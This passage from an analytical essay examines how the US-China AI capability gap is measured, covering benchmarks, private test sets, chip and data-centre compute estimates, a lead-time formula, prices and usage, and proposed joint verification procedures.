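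This interest seems to have affected the publicity more than the measurements. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. In May 2026 it reported a result less favourable to American companies: DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Between those reports, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far, though still behind the American leaders. Its estimate of an eight-month gap is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI, a private organisation, has calculated since 2023. CAISI may overstate the gap slightly, but a large distortion would be hard to reconcile with Epoch's result.

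Chinese officials have objected to a different American claim. On 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation, which is training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Beijing called such accusations unfounded, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, but it did not dispute any test score in that reply.

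A Chinese institute could rerun the public benchmarks on DeepSeek's model and publish its own results. But the best American models are closed, so it could test them only through the companies' public services, with the safeguards on, if it could get access at all. An American estimate of the gap therefore rests on better access to both countries' models than a Chinese estimate would, and Beijing cannot confirm the results for the American models.

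#### Private test questions

Private questions prevent models from relying on memorised answers. This helps meet the second condition by making a score harder to manipulate, but it also makes the score harder to check. CAISI had not published a full description of PortBench when it reported the results, and nobody outside CAISI can check whether the tasks contain errors or happen to suit American models.

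Test questions are easier to keep private when the model is open-weight. CAISI could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on machines it controlled, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. To test a closed model, an outsider normally sends the questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could in principle record them. The ARC Prize Foundation calls the ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used "semi-private" because a limited number of third parties may have seen it. If any questions leaked this way, American developers were more likely than DeepSeek to have them, which would make the gap between American models and DeepSeek's look larger.

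The relation between a test and capability also changes over time, so repeat tests only partly meet the fourth condition. When the best models approach full marks, testers have to replace the tasks, and a lag measured on the old tasks is not directly comparable with one measured on the new ones.

### Chips, power and training compute

Outside analysts cannot test a model that its developer keeps private. But training it required chips and electricity, so analysts can estimate a country's supply of both and consider how capable its best unreleased model might be.

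#### Sales and smuggling

Chip makers report their revenue, and exporters to China need a licence for advanced chips, so part of the trade is recorded outside China. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that Chinese orders for the H200 had been few because China was trying to make its own chips.

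Sales of the H200 could therefore fall while China's total computing power grows. Using imports to check Chinese GDP has the same weakness. To count domestic chips, an analyst would need production figures from Chinese companies, and no foreign seller would have records to confirm them.

Smuggled chips do not appear in export records. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes an American investigation into possible smuggling by an executive linked to the company Megaspeed International. Such an investigation may establish what one company did, but not how many chips reached China in total.

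An analyst can instead estimate the total as a remainder, by subtracting the chips that known buyers hold from those the manufacturer sold. Small errors in these figures can change the result greatly. Suppose a manufacturer has sold 5 million chips and known buyers appear to hold 4.7 million, which leaves 300,000. If the estimate for known buyers could be wrong by 5 per cent, or 235,000 chips, the remainder could be anywhere from 65,000 to 535,000. Some of those chips may also be in warehouses or with small buyers nobody counted.

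Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad, which the Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November 2026. Neither a count of chips inside China nor a count of chips owned by Chinese companies would include these rented chips. The Binhai zone's GDP raised a similar question about whether to attribute work to the place where it happens or to the company that does it.

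#### Data centres seen from above

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates their power capacity from satellite images, building permits and companies' announcements. The cooling equipment is especially useful because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building must remove. An analyst can count the cooling units in an image, multiply by the heat each can remove, and get a rough upper limit on the power used inside. Permits for backup generators or a new substation give a second estimate.

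The analyst estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and cooling. A 150-megawatt site can run 100,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, or 75,000 at 2 kilowatts. Older or less efficient chips also do less calculation with the same electricity, so two sites with equal power may differ greatly in computing capacity. Images do not show whether the chips are in use, or whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

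Building a data centre to deceive foreign analysts would be expensive. Hiding real capacity, for example by spreading chips over many ordinary buildings, would cost less. Power estimates are therefore better evidence of a country's minimum capacity than of its maximum.

National electricity supply is a much worse proxy, since China generates about twice as much as the United States and still trails it in AI. Headcount is no better. According to Qian, the GovAI researcher, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, yet its models were only months behind the American ones.

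#### The compute behind one model

Analysts estimate the training compute of a single model in two main ways. The first starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × calculations per second × share of that speed achieved × training time in seconds

Suppose a developer trained a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and achieved 35 per cent of their top speed. The training compute is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations. If the analyst knows only that the developer used 8,000 to 12,000 chips for 60 to 120 days at 25 to 50 per cent of their top speed, the result lies between 1.0 × 10²⁵ and 6.2 × 10²⁵, a sixfold range. The analyst's three figures are unlikely to all be too high or all too low, so the probable range is narrower, but an error of a factor of two would not be surprising.

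The second method estimates the number of training calculations from the size of the model and its training data. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter in use for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 50 billion parameters in use, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations. Outsiders can read the number of parameters from an open-weight model but depend on the developer for the number of tokens.

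This method covers only pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further on particular skills, and this later stage now uses far more computing power than it used to. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute would fall from 67 per cent in early 2024 to 7 per cent by late 2026, while the share of later training would rise from 5 to 55 per cent. If so, an estimate of pre-training alone would cover 93 per cent of their training compute in early 2024 but only 11 per cent in late 2026. These figures are for OpenAI and Anthropic as whole companies, so the proportions may be quite different for a single model or for Chinese developers.

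### How far compute determines capability

Developers also learn to get more from the same amount of calculation. Analysts therefore use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that hardware and spending increase training compute fivefold each year and better algorithms triple efficiency. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year.

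If one country uses *r* times as much training compute as another, the follower's algorithms are *a* times as efficient as the leader's, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then

lead in years = ln(*r*/*a*) / ln(*g*)

If the leader has eight times the follower's compute and their algorithms are equally good, the lead is ln 8 / ln 15, or about 0.77 years (roughly nine months). If the follower's algorithms are three times as efficient, the leader has only 8/3, or about 2.7, times as much effective compute, and the lead falls to about four months. The table also shows how the lead changes if the estimated compute ratio is off by a factor of two in either direction.

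| Leader's compute advantage | Lead if algorithms are equally efficient | Lead if the follower's are three times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6 months | 1 month |
| 8 times | 9 months | 4 months |
| 16 times | 12 months | 7 months |

An analyst who estimates an eightfold compute advantage, give or take a factor of two, and cannot say which column applies would have to accept any lead from one month to a year. Nearly all recent benchmark estimates fall within that range, so the compute figures could neither confirm nor refute them. The figures would be more useful against an extreme claim. For the country with an eighth of the compute to be a year ahead, its algorithms would need to be about 120 times as efficient as its rival's (8 × 15), which is hard to believe.

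Distillation makes the compute figures even less informative. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from the leader's compute without buying it, and in the formula this looks the same as better algorithms. If the American accusations are correct, *a* depends partly on how much access Chinese developers have to American models, which can change within weeks when a company blocks accounts.

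Estimating AI capability from compute requires calibration, as does estimating GDP from night lights, which was calibrated on countries with trusted GDP figures. American companies could supply the trusted cases for compute, but the resulting relation between compute and capability would partly reflect the quality of American algorithms, and the quality of Chinese algorithms may differ.

An analyst could estimate a separate value of *a* for China from its test scores. If tests show a lag of eight months, the leader has about six times as much effective compute (15^(8/12)). If the leader has eight times as much actual compute, the follower's algorithms must be about 1.3 times as efficient as the leader's. But the analyst would get the same 1.3 after missing some smuggled chips, or if leaked questions had raised the follower's scores. A separate *a* would hide either error, just as a separate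 lights elasticity for each country can hide an exaggerated growth rate.

Inputs therefore meet the second condition fairly well, since chips and power are expensive, but they do badly on the first and fourth. The third is also a problem, because export controls give buyers a strong reason to hide chips and chip makers a reason to avoid finding out where the chips ended up.

### Prices, downloads and paid use

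Buyers may also reveal something about capability, because people who use a model every day notice when another one is better.

Prices are the easiest evidence to collect. Using advertised prices, UK AISI calculated that one run of its network attack cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

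Price is a poor measure of capability. GLM-5.2 costs almost 40 times as much as DeepSeek's model, but on short hacking tasks the institute matched the two with American models released only about three months apart. A low price can reflect an efficient model, a company that sells below cost to win customers, or competition from other firms that host the same open-weight model. The price per token can also mislead, because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same job. DeepSeek V4 Pro charges more than twice as much per input token as GPT-5.4 mini, but less per output token. In CAISI's tests, the DeepSeek model's total cost ranged from 53 per cent less than the American model's to 41 per cent more, depending on the benchmark.

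Downloads are a worse measure. In 2025 CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. That shows growing interest, but not how much the models are used. One company may download a model once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated program may download it a thousand times and never use it. Anyone can inflate the count at almost no cost. Closed models have no downloads, so a ranking by downloads leaves out the best American models.

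Paid use is harder to fake, because somebody has to pay for every request. Some online services sell access to many developers' models, and their records show which ones customers choose. But those records cover only the services' own customers, and large companies often buy directly from a developer. Customers also choose models based on price, language, speed and habit. If Washington banned Chinese models, their share of paid use in the United States would collapse even though the models had not changed.

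Requests also do not always go to the model the customer chose. In September 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending some of their users' requests to its Claude models. If that is true, some of the use recorded for Chinese models was use of an American one. Outsiders who test a Chinese model through the company's website have to trust that the company's own model is answering. They can be sure if they run the downloaded model themselves, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

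### Attempts at joint measurement

No single outsider can satisfy both Washington and Beijing, so a figure that both accepted would probably have to come from a shared procedure.

Allied governments have begun to cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together public institutes that test AI. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that the network had met in Seoul to continue work on international best practice, and NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says the network has published a list of key practices. China was not among the founding members. Shared practices could remove some of the accidental differences between testers, such as different token budgets. The joint test of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can use the same method, though those two had similar interests.

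#### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

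Public accounts of the dialogue mention no common measure of capability. The nearest thing is in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which quotes Bessent as saying in November that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They could do this without testing each other's models or revealing any results.

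The Chinese account is about risk. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three likely subjects for the November round:

- common definitions and grades of AI risk, such as which kinds of model behaviour count as a severe loss of control
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country does not report them
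- a broader framework for discussing AI in which China takes full part and more countries have a say.

If the two sides agreed on grades of risk, they could end up with common tests, since they would need some way to decide which grade a model belongs in. Incident reports would be a new official statistic, though, and each government would have a reason to withhold its own, because the country that reported most honestly might look the most careless.

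Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

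Beliefs about the gap already affect the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, said that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more freedom to approve the talks. Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. An agreed measure that showed a small gap might make Washington less willing to talk.

#### What a verified comparison would require

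A procedure that both governments could trust would have to stop each of them from changing the questions or the model after seeing the results. Digital fingerprints would help. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file in any way changes the code, but nobody can work out the file from the code. A test could run as follows:

1. Each side writes a set of tasks and publishes its fingerprint.
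2. Each developer publishes the fingerprint of the model it will submit.
3. The models attempt both sets of tasks on computers that both sides have inspected, and only the scores leave the room.
4. Both sides publish the tasks, so that anyone can confirm that the fingerprints match.

The fingerprints prove only that nobody swapped a file, so a government that wanted to look weak could still submit an older model. The two sides would also need to check the inputs to training, for instance with chips that record how much training they have done, or with inspectors who compare a data centre's power use with what the developer reported.

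The main objection to these checks is that they could expose secrets. A model's parameters fit on a few storage devices, so a developer that has spent billions of dollars on them would worry that a rival might copy them during the test. Inspectors would learn where a country keeps its chips, which could help an enemy choose what to attack. Step 4 is a problem for the most important subjects, because published tasks on hacking or biological weapons could teach people the dangerous skills that the test was meant to measure. If the tasks stay secret, outsiders can't check them. Records kept by chips would also miss smuggled chips whose owners had disabled the recording.

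Testing models that are already public avoids the worst of these risks. OpenAI has published open-weight models, and CAISI included one when it tested DeepSeek in 2025. American and Chinese institutes could each run the same tasks on that model and on a DeepSeek model without either country revealing secrets. Since the models and tasks would be identical, any difference in results would come from the testers, and each government could see how far to trust the other's figures.
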